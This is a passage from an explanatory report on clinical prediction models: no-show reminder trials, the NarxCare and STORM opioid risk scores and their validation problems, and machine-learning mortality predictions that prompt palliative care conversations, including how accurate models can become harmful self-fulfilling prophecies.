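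### Do targeted reminders work elsewhere?

Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed eight controlled studies in which a model chose which patients got extra attention. Text messages cut no-shows by about 9% in relative terms in one trial of 158,669 appointments. Phone calls cut them by a median of 39% across three trials. No-shows fell by 45% when a patient navigator, a trained staff member, spent up to ten minutes on the phone working out how to get the patient to a cancer clinic. The evidence on overbooking was too poor to tell whether it affected attendance, but clinics ran about half an hour longer in an endoscopy trial that tested it.

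A no-show rate can fall because more patients cancel, even if no more of them see a doctor. In the largest phone-call trial, the calls probably did not raise attendance, and the navigator's calls led to more cancellations. When a patient cancels early, the clinic can offer the slot to someone else, but the patient who cancelled still hasn't had the appointment.

The newer trials have had mixed results. Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*, randomised 59,994 flagged patients at Penn Medicine in Pennsylvania to receive either the usual text reminders or those reminders plus an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. Completed appointments rose from 75.9% to 77.8% with the added call, and the increase was largest among Black patients. In Zurich, calls from a scheduling coordinator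 made no visible difference.

| Setting | What flagged patients were offered | No-shows without it | No-shows with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | Call from a scheduler | 36% | 33% |
| US cancer clinic | Calls from a patient navigator | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Penn Medicine | Automated call | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Zurich MRI | Call from a scheduling coordinator | 22.0% | 21.9% |

The Zurich trial was small, with 274 patients in the call group and 460 in the control group. By a rough calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a six-percentage-point decrease in no-shows to a six-point increase, so it doesn't contradict the MetroHealth result. The coordinator reached only 58% of the patients and didn't try the others again. Patients who answered missed fewer scans than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%), but this is poor evidence that the conversation helped, since people who answer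 the phone may also be more likely to keep appointments.

These trials compare flagged patients who got extra help with flagged patients who didn't, so none of them shows that the prediction itself was useful. The best argument for the model is that staff can't phone everybody, but testing what it adds would require comparing calls to flagged patients with the same number of calls to patients chosen some other way. Oikonomidi and colleagues found no study that had compared targeted with untargeted reminders.

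### Clerks with a call list in the NHS

The NHS evidence is more discouraging on close inspection. The announcement of the software with back-up bookings relied on a pilot in Mid and South Essex, where no-shows fell by 30% in six months. National Health Executive reports that the pilot prevented 377 missed appointments and that the trust saw 1,910 more patients, so prevented absences can account for only about a fifth of the increase. Back-up bookings may account for many of the rest. If so, it would help to know how long people waited.

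*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) describes how clerical staff at another large English trust used a different model in 2024. The model sorted patients into low, medium and high risk, and staff were supposed to phone the high-risk patients first, confirm that they were coming and offer help such as transport or an interpreter. No-shows fell significantly in three of the nine outpatient services. All three were also trying other ways to reduce absences, and one had phoned only 3% of its patients.

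In one service that joined later, staff phoned 53% of the high-risk patients. The observers' notes suggest that staff left out few of the other 47% as a deliberate override based on a considered judgement about the patient. Staff were short of time, unsure whom to call, or struggling with the software. Some had never phoned patients as part of their job, and one said they hadn't signed up to work in a call centre. The calls staff did make were often just reminders, lasting as little as 20 seconds, with no offer of help.

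Some staff also avoided patients who might not speak English. All three observers noticed staff apparently skipping names that were "not obviously British". The supplier had removed ethnicity and other protected characteristics from the model because of concerns about bias, but staff reintroduced bias when they chose which patients to skip. A human decision to set aside a prediction is therefore not automatically a safeguard, and the patients who lost out here were probably among those who most needed an interpreter.

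### What a scheduler would need to override well

The most useful fact missing from the score is why the patient missed earlier appointments. Patients in the NHS pilot often said they had tried to cancel by phone or email but the message hadn't got through. If such a patient then doesn't come, the record will show a missed appointment, and the patient's next score will be higher because of the hospital's own failure. At Penn Medicine, the most common reason patients gave for missing an appointment was that they hadn't known about it (22% of 186 people surveyed). A scheduler who knew that this was the reason would correct the patient's phone number or address and see no reason to double-book.

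Schedulers also need permission not to double-book a slot. If managers judge them by how full the clinic is, a scheduler who doesn't double-book someone with a bad attendance record takes a risk that benefits only the patient. There may also be medical reasons not to double-book, such as a frail patient who can't sit in a waiting room for an hour. Clinicians would have to pass these on, because schedulers may not see them. When the patient needs a different day, transport or an interpreter, the person on the phone should be able to arrange it. Some of the NHS clerks couldn't rebook an appointment and had to hand the request to another team.

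This discretion needs limits because it would otherwise also protect a clerk who skips patients with unfamiliar names. Asking staff for a short reason each time they use it would make that harder to hide.

I know of no study that has measured how often schedulers override these predictions, or whether they are right to. The closest evidence on double-booking comes from *Success of Automated Algorithmic Scheduling in an Outpatient Setting* (Cronin and Kimball, 2014), an old trial of daily printed recommendations at a Boston dermatology department. Doctors saw 15.7 patients per session with the recommendations and 15.2 without. Schedulers sometimes booked more patients than the program advised, for urgent cases or because a doctor asked, but the researchers didn't measure how often this happened or how long patients waited.

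Schedulers' overrides would be fairly easy to count. A booking system could record each recommendation to double-book, what the scheduler did, and who turned up. If flagged patients whom schedulers chose not to double-book turned up more often than those they did, the schedulers would be using information that the model lacks. Phone calls are harder to assess this way, because a successful call gets the patient to attend and so makes the prediction wrong.

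## Opioid risk scores and the patients who carry them

An opioid risk score can reach any doctor or pharmacist the patient visits in the state, including those seeing the patient for the first time, whereas a missed-appointment score usually matters only at the hospital that calculates it. Opioids are strong painkillers, such as oxycodone and morphine, that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. The US overdose death rate for all drugs rose from 8.2 to 32.6 per 100,000 people between 2002 and 2022, according to *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025). States responded partly by setting up prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases in which pharmacies record the opioids and other controlled drugs they dispense. Clinicians, pharmacists and other authorised users searched these databases 1.4 billion times in 2023.

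Two systems estimate opioid risk on a national scale. NarxCare, a commercial product from Bamboo Health, shows prescribers and pharmacists scores based on the state databases. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it. The other system, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), belongs to VA, which also runs the REACH VET suicide prevention programme.

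### How NarxCare calculates a score

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes two kinds of score, both running from 000 to 999. Narx Scores compare a patient's prescriptions with those of other people in the state's database, separately for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. The Overdose Risk Score compares the patient's prescriptions with those of people who died of accidental overdoses.

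For a Narx Score, the software counts the patient's prescribers and pharmacies, adds up the doses, and counts the days on which prescriptions overlapped. It does this for the past two months, six months, year and two years. It then converts each result into a value from 0 to 99, roughly a percentile, and takes a weighted average. Bamboo Health gives the example of a patient who had 15 prescribers and six pharmacies in two years:

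| Factor | Average value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The software then appends the number of active opioid prescriptions, here 2, as a third digit, so the score is 632. A score of 635 would mean three more active prescriptions, not a slightly higher percentile.

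The calculation leaves out why the patient needed the drugs. Someone with cancer may get opioids from a surgeon, an oncologist and a palliative care doctor. That counts as three prescribers, and the dose is often high. In one analysis of prescription records, about a fifth of the patients who met a common definition of "doctor and pharmacy shopping" had cancer. *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* cites Kate Nicholson of the National Pain Advocacy Center, who said that patients of group practices can also appear to have several prescribers.

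Bamboo Health acknowledges that very different prescription patterns can produce the same opioid score, and it tells clinicians to look at the prescriptions behind the number. One of its teaching cases is a man with back pain, 17 prescribers and a score of 671. The company explains that he may have so many prescribers because different doctors staff his clinic, or because he had to rely on emergency departments.

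The Overdose Risk Score comes from logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of inputs. The developers fitted it to more than 5,000 overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, and to about 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who hadn't died of an overdose. The version that Bamboo Health described in 2023 had nine inputs. The total opioid dose over the past year counted most, followed by the number of pharmacies. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes a newer version with ten variables, which also accounts for age and gender. The state data contain no record of mental illness, lung disease or a previous overdose, which can all affect a patient's risk.

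Some patients score higher because they are being treated for addiction. Buprenorphine and methadone, the main medicines for opioid addiction, are opioids, and the 2023 version counted them towards the patient's total dose. Bamboo Health warned clinicians that this could raise the score considerably.

### What a precision of 75% means

Bamboo Health reported that the original Overdose Risk Score had a precision, another name for positive predictive value, of 75%. A doctor could easily take this to mean that three in four patients with a high score will die of an overdose. But the company also reported a sensitivity of 57% and a false-positive rate of 19%, and these three figures fit together only if half the people in the test had died:

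57 ÷ (57 + 19) = 75%

Bamboo Health doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. Only about 1% of people in its full development data had died of an overdose, and with so few deaths, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%. Precision would probably be even lower among ordinary patients, because the developers picked about 100 comparison patients for each death instead of including everyone in the database.

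The company's second test used data from another state between 2017 and 2023, covering about 400 patients who died and 32,000 who didn't. The model flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of those who didn't, barely better than flagging people at random. People who scored 600 or more still had 4.4 times the odds of an overdose death compared with those who scored below 200, but in the original data they had at least 19 times the odds.

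Bamboo Health attributes the decline partly to illicit opioids, which had become a much larger cause of death and don't appear in prescription records, and partly to wider use of addiction medicines. It reports a precision of 73% and a sensitivity of 75% for the newer version. If it again tested equal numbers of people who had and hadn't died, the false-positive rate would be about 28%.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild NarxCare's model from Bamboo Health's documentation, using California's prescription database and a set of commercial insurance claims. Their models reached a precision of only 1% to 32%. They suggest that NarxCare may rely on undisclosed inputs or processing, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data.

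Differences in how common the outcomes were could explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues had no overdose deaths to predict, so they predicted addiction treatment in the California data, which about 1% of patients received, and a diagnosis of opioid-related harm in the insurance data, which about 11% received. A model with the sensitivity and false-positive rate that Bamboo Health first reported would have a precision of about 3% in the California data and 27% in the insurance data. The results therefore show how badly the 75% figure could mislead a doctor, but not that NarxCare performs worse than its maker claims.

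Cochran and colleagues at the University of Utah led the best-known independent study, which covered 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. They called the Narx Score a "useful initial screening tool" for opioid misuse, but they compared it with answers to a questionnaire about drug use, not with overdoses. Patients who were in worse pain, retired or disabled were more likely to have a high score without reporting misuse.

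McElfresh, Chen and colleagues found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan (*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, 2023). The score predicted opioid-related outcomes about as well as simple warning signs did. Nobody had published separate results for different groups of patients, or tested whether showing clinicians the score helped or harmed anyone.

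### Reports of refused treatment

McElfresh and colleagues cite a 2021 WIRED article by Maia Szalavitz about patients harmed in connection with NarxCare, including a woman whom doctors turned away when she was in severe pain. In Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), Beverly Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a volunteer group for people with pain, says providers keep turning away patients who take opioids long term or have acute pain. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* quotes the pain specialist Lynn Webster, who reviewed the records of a doctor accused of improper prescribing. The accusation was "totally based on a risk score", according to Webster, who found nothing in the records to justify an investigation.

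These accounts are good evidence that some patients and doctors have suffered, but they don't show how often this happens or how much the score contributed. Opioid prescriptions have fallen by nearly half since 2012, for many reasons. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* describes how federal guidelines from 2016 led to blanket limits on doses and supplies for new patients. A doctor who had already decided to prescribe fewer opioids might have refused the same patient without seeing a score.

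Researchers could estimate the score's effect by comparing patients with similar prescription histories before and after their state introduced NarxCare, and over the same period in states without it. The databases record only the drugs that pharmacies dispense, so to find refused requests, the researchers would have to look for patients whose supply suddenly stopped, or ask patients directly. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, a 2025 article, reports no evidence that NarxCare is safe or reduces overdose deaths, which also means that nobody has measured how much harm it does.

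Clinicians might follow a high score against their own judgement because they fear prosecution. The Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit research group, told Axios that providers worry the Drug Enforcement Administration will prosecute them if they prescribe to someone with a high score. If so, clinicians can reduce their own legal risk by refusing to prescribe, but most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the patient. Even if a doctor overrides the score, a pharmacist can still decline to fill the prescription, or an insurer can decline to pay for it.

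Bamboo Health replies that clinicians should never use NarxCare as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing medicine, a warning that appears throughout its manuals. The warning makes the intended use clear, but it is easy to satisfy, because a doctor with doubts about a patient can almost always name a second reason for refusing, even if the score raised those doubts.

### How a refusal can raise the next score

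A patient who can't get a prescription from one doctor will often try another. The refusal adds nothing to the score, because no pharmacy dispenses anything. But if the second doctor prescribes and a new pharmacy fills the prescription, the patient has an extra prescriber and pharmacy.

Bamboo Health's example tables show roughly how much this matters, though the real tables differ by state. Suppose a patient has had one prescriber and one pharmacy, then gets the same drug at the same dose from a second doctor and a second pharmacy within two months. The average value rises from about 11 to 21 for prescribers and from 16 to 30 for pharmacies. With the weights in the table above, the patient's score rises by about 30 points.

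If the new supply overlaps with the old one by six days, the score rises by about another 25. The software counts overlapping days only when the prescriptions come from different prescribers, so collecting a refill from the same doctor six days early would add nothing. A patient who changes doctors because of a refusal can therefore look riskier while taking the same medicine.

An override doesn't lower the score. A doctor may examine the patient, decide the treatment is appropriate and write this in the chart, but NarxCare doesn't use that decision. It does use the resulting prescription, and doses make up half of a Narx Score. The next clinician sees a score that is just as high, or higher, with no sign that a colleague has already reviewed it. The score falls only as prescriptions age, and they stay in the calculation for two years.

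Clinicians know that such labels can harm patients. HealthDay's *Primary Care Clinicians Frequently Do Not Document Opioid Misuse* (2026) describes a survey with 1,530 responses from primary care clinicians. Over the past year, 87.3% had recognised opioid misuse in their patients, but only 61.2% had documented it. The most common barrier was fear of causing stigma, which 38.5% mentioned. Leaving misuse out of the chart can also be dangerous, since the next doctor may need to know. But clinicians can decide what to write, whereas NarxCare's scores appear automatically. Many record systems show them at the top of the chart or beside the patient's vital signs.

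The scores also appear in care that has little to do with overdoses. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications* took patients' scores from their medical records to study complications and health care use after knee replacement. The research question is reasonable, but a surgical team that adopted the score would be using it for something its developers didn't design it to do.

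### The petitions to the Food and Drug Administration

In April 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to declare NarxCare an improperly labelled medical device, order a recall, and tell health care providers not to use the scores. Bamboo Health said the product was exempt because it made no clinical recommendations. The FDA rejected the petition that July, saying that petitions can't be used to request enforcement action, so it never decided whether NarxCare was a medical device.

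The Doctor Patient Forum filed a second petition in spring 2025, asking for a formal review of that question, clear rules for risk-scoring software and independent scrutiny of the algorithms. By May 2025 the FDA had received more than 1,000 comments. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues still described NarxCare as avoiding review before sale, even though FDA guidance treats software that gives a risk score for a disease or condition as a device.

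Bamboo Health has described the score's purpose in different ways. In its 2023 overview, it wrote that the score indicates the "likelihood of an unintentional overdose death". It now tells patients that the score "does not predict" whether anyone will have an overdose, and only measures how far their prescriptions resemble those of people who did. McElfresh and colleagues found a similar contradiction, in which marketing materials described the score as a way to raise awareness while user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges. It is hard for a doctor to keep in mind during an appointment that a patient whose prescriptions resemble those of people who died is not necessarily likely to die.

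### STORM and its mandatory reviews

STORM covers VA patients who have an opioid prescription. It uses their medical records to estimate the risk of an overdose, a suicide-related event or death, and updates the estimate daily. Its dashboard shows a percentage, the factors that contributed to it, the patient's other clinicians, and measures that could make treatment safer. These include naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, physical therapy, and a lower opioid dose.

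| | NarxCare | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | Dispensed controlled drugs | VA medical records |
| Who sees it | Prescribers and pharmacists | VA clinicians |
| Required response to a high score | None from the maker | Case review for the highest scores |
| Original test | Deaths and matched patients in one state | 1,135,601 VA patients with opioid prescriptions |

STORM's developers tested it on nearly all the patients VA intended it for, but McElfresh and colleagues report that it predicts less well for women, older veterans and veterans who aren't white.

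In March 2018 VA required its medical centres to review the cases of patients in the top 1% of STORM scores. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes how VA randomised two parts of the policy. Half of the centres received a notice warning that they would get extra support and oversight if they completed too few reviews; *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* gives the cut-off as 97%. VA also randomly assigned centres to extend the reviews to the top 5% either 9 or 15 months after the notice, which made four groups.

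The staggered start allows a fair comparison because chance decided which centres started first. Between the ninth and fifteenth months, some centres had to review patients in the top 5% but outside the top 1%, and others did not. STORM scores were available at all the centres, so if fewer patients died at those that started early, the required review would be the likely reason.

The protocol predates the results, so it can't show whether the reviews reduced deaths or changed prescribing. McElfresh and colleagues mention randomised evaluations of STORM's effects on patients but don't give the findings.

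The trial can't isolate the effect of the label, because staff at every centre could see the scores. Requiring a review may also strengthen the label's effect, since staff probably pay more attention to a patient on a list they must work through than to one with a high percentage on a dashboard. An effect of the reviews could therefore come from better decisions, closer attention, or more caution about prescribing. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what staff changed after each review.

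*Learning health systems* lists reduced opioid prescribing among the evaluation's main outcomes. A reduction could mean safer treatment or untreated pain, and researchers have linked forced dose reductions to a higher risk of overdose. Deaths are therefore a better test of the policy than prescriptions, and patients' pain matters too. STORM gives reviewers options other than continuing or stopping the drug, whereas a pharmacist looking at a NarxCare score mostly has to decide whether to fill a prescription.

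### What patients can see and correct

Patients can't access NarxCare, but they can ask the state's monitoring programme for a copy of their prescription record, which contains the data behind the scores. They or their doctor can also ask the programme to correct mistakes. A correction could help someone whose record includes another person's prescriptions, but it wouldn't help a patient whose record is accurate yet misleading, such as the man who may have seen a different doctor at each visit to his clinic.

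Checking the score itself is harder. Patients could use the published method to estimate their Narx Score, but only with their state's conversion tables. They also cannot verify what data the score uses. In 2022 the California Society of Addiction Medicine pointed out in a letter to the state's justice department that Bamboo Health's marketing materials contradicted its claim to use only prescription data. The company now says that NarxCare has never used criminal records, medical claims or electronic health records, though it told Axios that four states had asked for extra information, such as a patient's overdose history.

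Bamboo Health advises patients who think a provider has wrongly refused them medicine to speak to the provider, or to contact the state's monitoring programme or medical board. But the provider may already distrust them. *Automated opioid risk scores* argues that these systems can cause epistemic injustice, a philosopher's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by giving their word too little weight. A patient may have an innocent explanation for a high score, but someone misusing opioids might give the same one. The most useful thing the patient can do is probably to ask the clinician to go through the list of prescriptions with them, because it is easy to check there whether, for example, several prescribers work at the same group practice.

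## Predictions of death and the care that follows

A high opioid risk score may keep a patient from getting one drug, but a prediction that the patient will soon die can affect every later treatment decision. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, describes predicting death and survival as the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, which manages symptoms and supports people with serious illnesses.

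Some cancer centres use these predictions to prompt a serious illness conversation, in which clinician and patient discuss how the illness is likely to progress and what the patient wants from treatment. Most patients with cancer die without a documented conversation of this kind. Clinicians lack time, fear taking away hope, and tend to be too optimistic. Oncologists fail to identify more than half of the patients who have only 6 to 12 months to live, according to *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020).

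### The weekly list at the University of Pennsylvania

In 2019, Manz and colleagues tested a model at nine of the university's cancer clinics. The model used health records to estimate each patient's probability of dying within 180 days. All 78 clinicians in the trial had trained in serious illness conversations.

Every Thursday, each clinician received an email with the number of conversations they had recorded in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk among those with appointments the following week. The list left out anyone with a risk below 10% and described the rest as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a text reminder to consider having one.

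Clinicians got a text reminder for a patient unless they opted out by ticking a box on the list. They could also read the text and decide not to raise the subject.

The clinics started using the system in a random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Before a clinic started, the model scored its patients but nobody saw the results, so the researchers could compare similar patients with and without the prompts. Clinicians recorded conversations in 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients before the prompts and 15.2% after. The rate also rose by nearly two percentage points among patients the model hadn't flagged, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

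The trial can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the emails and texts. An experiment with written cases suggests that the prediction alone does little to change what doctors recommend. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, asked 51 oncologists to estimate the life expectancy of three patients with advanced lung cancer, before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. The share of reasonably accurate answers rose from 55% to 76%, as expected, because the researchers had made the algorithm accurate. But the oncologists almost never changed their minds about palliative care or about discussing future care. Many had already recommended both, so there was limited room for change. A doctor in a busy clinic may also know that a conversation is due and still need a reminder to have it.

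### Treatment in the last two weeks of life

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, reported the trial's results after 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. The increase in conversations had largely lasted. Among patients who died, 7.5% with the prompts and 10.4% without them had received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days. Intensive care use, hospice enrolment and deaths in hospital didn't clearly change.

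The size of the effect on treatment is uncertain. After adjustment for clinic and period, the odds of such late treatment were 75% lower with the prompts. That would reduce the 10.4% figure to about 3%, a much larger fall than in the raw numbers. Only 24 patients in the comparison group received late treatment, so a few cases could change the estimate considerably. Among flagged patients alone, the difference could be due to chance.

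Oncologists regard chemotherapy this close to death as poor care because the patient suffers the side effects but has little time to benefit. But the measure counts only people who died. Suppose a patient stops a treatment that would have kept her alive for another year and dies two months later. She counts as a success because she had no chemotherapy in her last 14 days. Neither Penn report compares how long patients lived with and without the prompts, and the researchers didn't measure quality of life.

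During the study, 35.2% of flagged patients died, compared with 3.4% of the others. The model separated the two groups well, but about two in three flagged patients were still alive at the end of follow-up, and 44% of the deaths were among patients it hadn't flagged. A 10% threshold would be terrible for stopping treatment, but it is defensible for starting a conversation, which can be useful to someone who lives for years.

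### Stronger prompts and automatic referrals

Penn kept the text reminders and tested two additions to them. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) randomised 4,450 patients whom the model had flagged as high-risk, along with their clinicians, to four groups. Clinicians in every group got the reminders. In one group, clinicians also got comparisons with their colleagues. In another, patients got a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. A third group had both additions, and the fourth had neither. Within six months, clinicians had recorded conversations with 14.1% of patients in the group with both additions and about 11% in each of the others. Rates of palliative care referral and of aggressive treatment near death didn't clearly differ between groups.

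The default was much stronger in BE-a-PAL, a Tennessee trial that compared automatic palliative care referrals with usual care for patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers (*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, 2025). Doctors could cancel a referral but had to record a reason, according to The ASCO Post's *How Embedding an Algorithm-Based Referral System Into Electronic Health Records*. CAPC's *How Embedding an Algorithm-Based Referral System Into the EHR Is Increasing Access* reports that 43.9% of high-risk patients in the automatic referral group had a palliative care consultation, compared with 8.3% under usual care.

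CancerNetwork's *Intervention Increases Palliative Cancer Care Consultations, Lowers EOL Care* reports that doctors let the referral stand for 265 patients (89.5%), and that 166 of those patients agreed to palliative care. Patients therefore turned down referrals more often than doctors did: 99 patients didn't take up the offer, while doctors cancelled about 31 referrals. It is less worrying that a default is hard for doctors to refuse if patients can easily refuse it.

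EMJ's *Algorithm-Based Referrals Enhance Palliative Care Access* reports that, among patients who died, 6.5% of those in the automatic referral group had chemotherapy near the end of life, compared with 16.1% of the others. But quality of life was similar in the two groups. Parikh's abstract, *Algorithm-based palliative care in patients with cancer*, reports that patients in both groups also felt heard and understood to a similar extent.

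Another approach is to have specialists review the predictions. In *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, the plan for a trial in primary care, palliative care doctors review the 40 highest-scoring patients each week. They can "snooze" a patient, which takes the name off the list for 90 days. This allows for the possibility that the patient will get worse, which a permanent dismissal would not.

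Many kinds of prompt seem to make recorded goals-of-care conversations more likely. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, not all of which used prediction models. The pooled odds of a recorded conversation were 3.3 times as high with a prompt, or 2.2 times as high in the randomised trials alone, none of which had a low risk of bias. A record that a conversation took place doesn't show how good it was, and only two of the 51 studies measured the quality of communication. Both found an improvement.

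### A conversation sooner, or less treatment?

On a hopeful reading of these results, the flag brings forward a conversation the patient already wanted. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, about half of the patients who were sent the questionnaire answered it, and 88% of those who answered wanted to know "all the details" from their care team. In an earlier trial that Manz and colleagues cite, giving clinicians a guide to these conversations reduced patients' anxiety and depression.

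The other reading is that the flag makes staff less willing to try treatments. Learning their prognosis would not necessarily make patients want less treatment. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 62% were willing to go through "everything" to possibly live longer, and respecting their wishes would mean more treatment for some of them.

Clinicians' hopes give some support to both readings. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses and social workers in New York before their clinics introduced a model that predicts death within six months. Several thought it would give patients time to see relatives, put their affairs in order or plan a funeral. But many of the benefits they expected involved less treatment. One oncologist thought a prediction would help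 him explain why not offering chemotherapy was reasonable, and a social worker hoped it would "temper some oncologists' optimism".

A nurse practitioner wanted other specialists to see the prediction too. She recalled a surgeon who had planned an amputation for a man with a very limited prognosis from cancer, and thought an alert might have prompted the surgeon to call the oncologist first. That call could spare a dying patient a pointless operation. But a reminder meant for one oncologist would become a risk label that every department can read, and a surgeon might decide against operating because of it, without calling the oncologist.

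The clinicians saw some of these dangers. They warned against relying on the number without clinical judgement, and said a model trained on past patients may not reflect new treatments. Nobody had used ALERT yet, so these interviews show only what staff expected. Late chemotherapy fell at Penn and in Tennessee, but that would happen under either reading. To find out which is right, researchers would have to ask patients what they wanted and check whether they got it.

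### Do patients know that a model prompted the talk?

Very little is known about whether patients are told of these predictions. Ethics boards judged the risk to be minimal, so they let the researchers run both Penn trials and BE-a-PAL without patients' individual consent. The Penn reports describe in detail what clinicians saw, but not whether clinicians told patients about the prediction. Takvorian and colleagues sent some patients a questionnaire about their preferences, but their article doesn't say whether it mentioned the model. In Tennessee, EMJ reports, nurse coordinators introduced palliative care to the patients, which they could have done without mentioning an algorithm.

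Clinicians in the ALERT study disagreed about whether to tell patients the prediction. Some wanted proof of its accuracy first. A social worker thought many of her Chinese immigrant patients would welcome a definite number, while an oncologist feared disturbing the peace that some patients reach as they decline. Patients who don't know about the prediction can still say what care they want, but they can't ask how often the model is wrong.

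### When a prediction of death helps to cause it

A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to treat the patient less. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically when this can happen without any apparent loss of accuracy in the model. The danger is realistic because doctors already use some prognostic scores to limit treatment. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

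Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients likely to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital no longer treats the patients radiotherapy would help most. Those patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model appear to work well.

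In a simpler invented example, a model flags 100 patients as likely to die and leaves another 100 unflagged. If doctors treat everyone, 60 flagged and 40 unflagged patients die. If the hospital instead stops treating the flagged patients, 80 of them die. Deaths among the unflagged stay at 40, so total deaths rise from 100 to 120.

The area under the curve (AUROC) here measures how well the flag separates patients who die from survivors. For a yes-or-no flag, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is the average of the proportion of flagged patients among those who died and the proportion of unflagged patients among those who survived.

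With everyone treated: (60/100 + 60/100) ÷ 2 = 0.60

With treatment withheld from flagged patients: (80/120 + 60/80) ÷ 2 = (0.667 + 0.75) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71

The policy killed 20 people and improved the model's measured accuracy. The positive predictive value also rose, from 60% to 80%.

### Why accuracy after deployment can't show benefit

Hospitals can't simply treat a rising AUROC as a warning either. In the example, treatment prevents 20 deaths among the 100 flagged patients. Suppose it would also prevent 20 deaths among the unflagged patients, so that 60 of them would die without it. The table shows four possible policies.

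| Policy | Flagged patients who die | Unflagged patients who die | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat nobody | 80 | 60 | 140 | 0.62 |
| Treat only unflagged patients | 80 | 40 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Treat everyone, with effective extra care for flagged patients | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |

A hospital that starts treating only unflagged patients has caused 20 deaths if it used to treat everyone, but has prevented 20 if it used to treat nobody, perhaps because the drug was scarce. Its records after the change are identical in both cases, including the AUROC of 0.71. The cases differ in what would have happened without the model, which those records don't contain.

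In the last row, extra care for flagged patients works so well that they die no more often than the others, and the AUROC falls to 0.50, no better than chance. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy would make the opposite mistake and switch off a model that had saved lives.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it hasn't changed the outcomes it predicts. Either the doctors treated patients as before, or their changes to treatment made no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated, as patients who would have died survive. But a model that prompts conversations could stay perfectly calibrated for death and still help people to die at home instead of in intensive care.

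The usual remedy for a model that has lost calibration is to update it with recent data, but this could make things worse. In the example, an updated model would raise flagged patients' predicted risk of death from 60% to 80%, a figure that would be accurate only for patients whom the hospital doesn't treat. Doctors would then have even more reason to withhold treatment, much as repeated refusals can raise a patient's opioid score.

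These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, which makes a rise or fall in AUROC even harder to interpret. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models kept or improved their AUROC even when treatment effects were moderate, which suggests that the problem doesn't require unusual conditions.

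### Studies that could show benefit

The best test is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns clinicians or clinics to see the predictions or not. Researchers then compare outcomes for all the patients in each group, flagged or not. In the invented example, there would be 120 deaths per 200 patients in the group with the model and 100 in the group without it, so the harm would be obvious whatever the AUROC. Randomising clinics makes more sense than randomising individual patients, because clinicians who get prompts about some patients may change how they treat their other patients, as happened at Penn.

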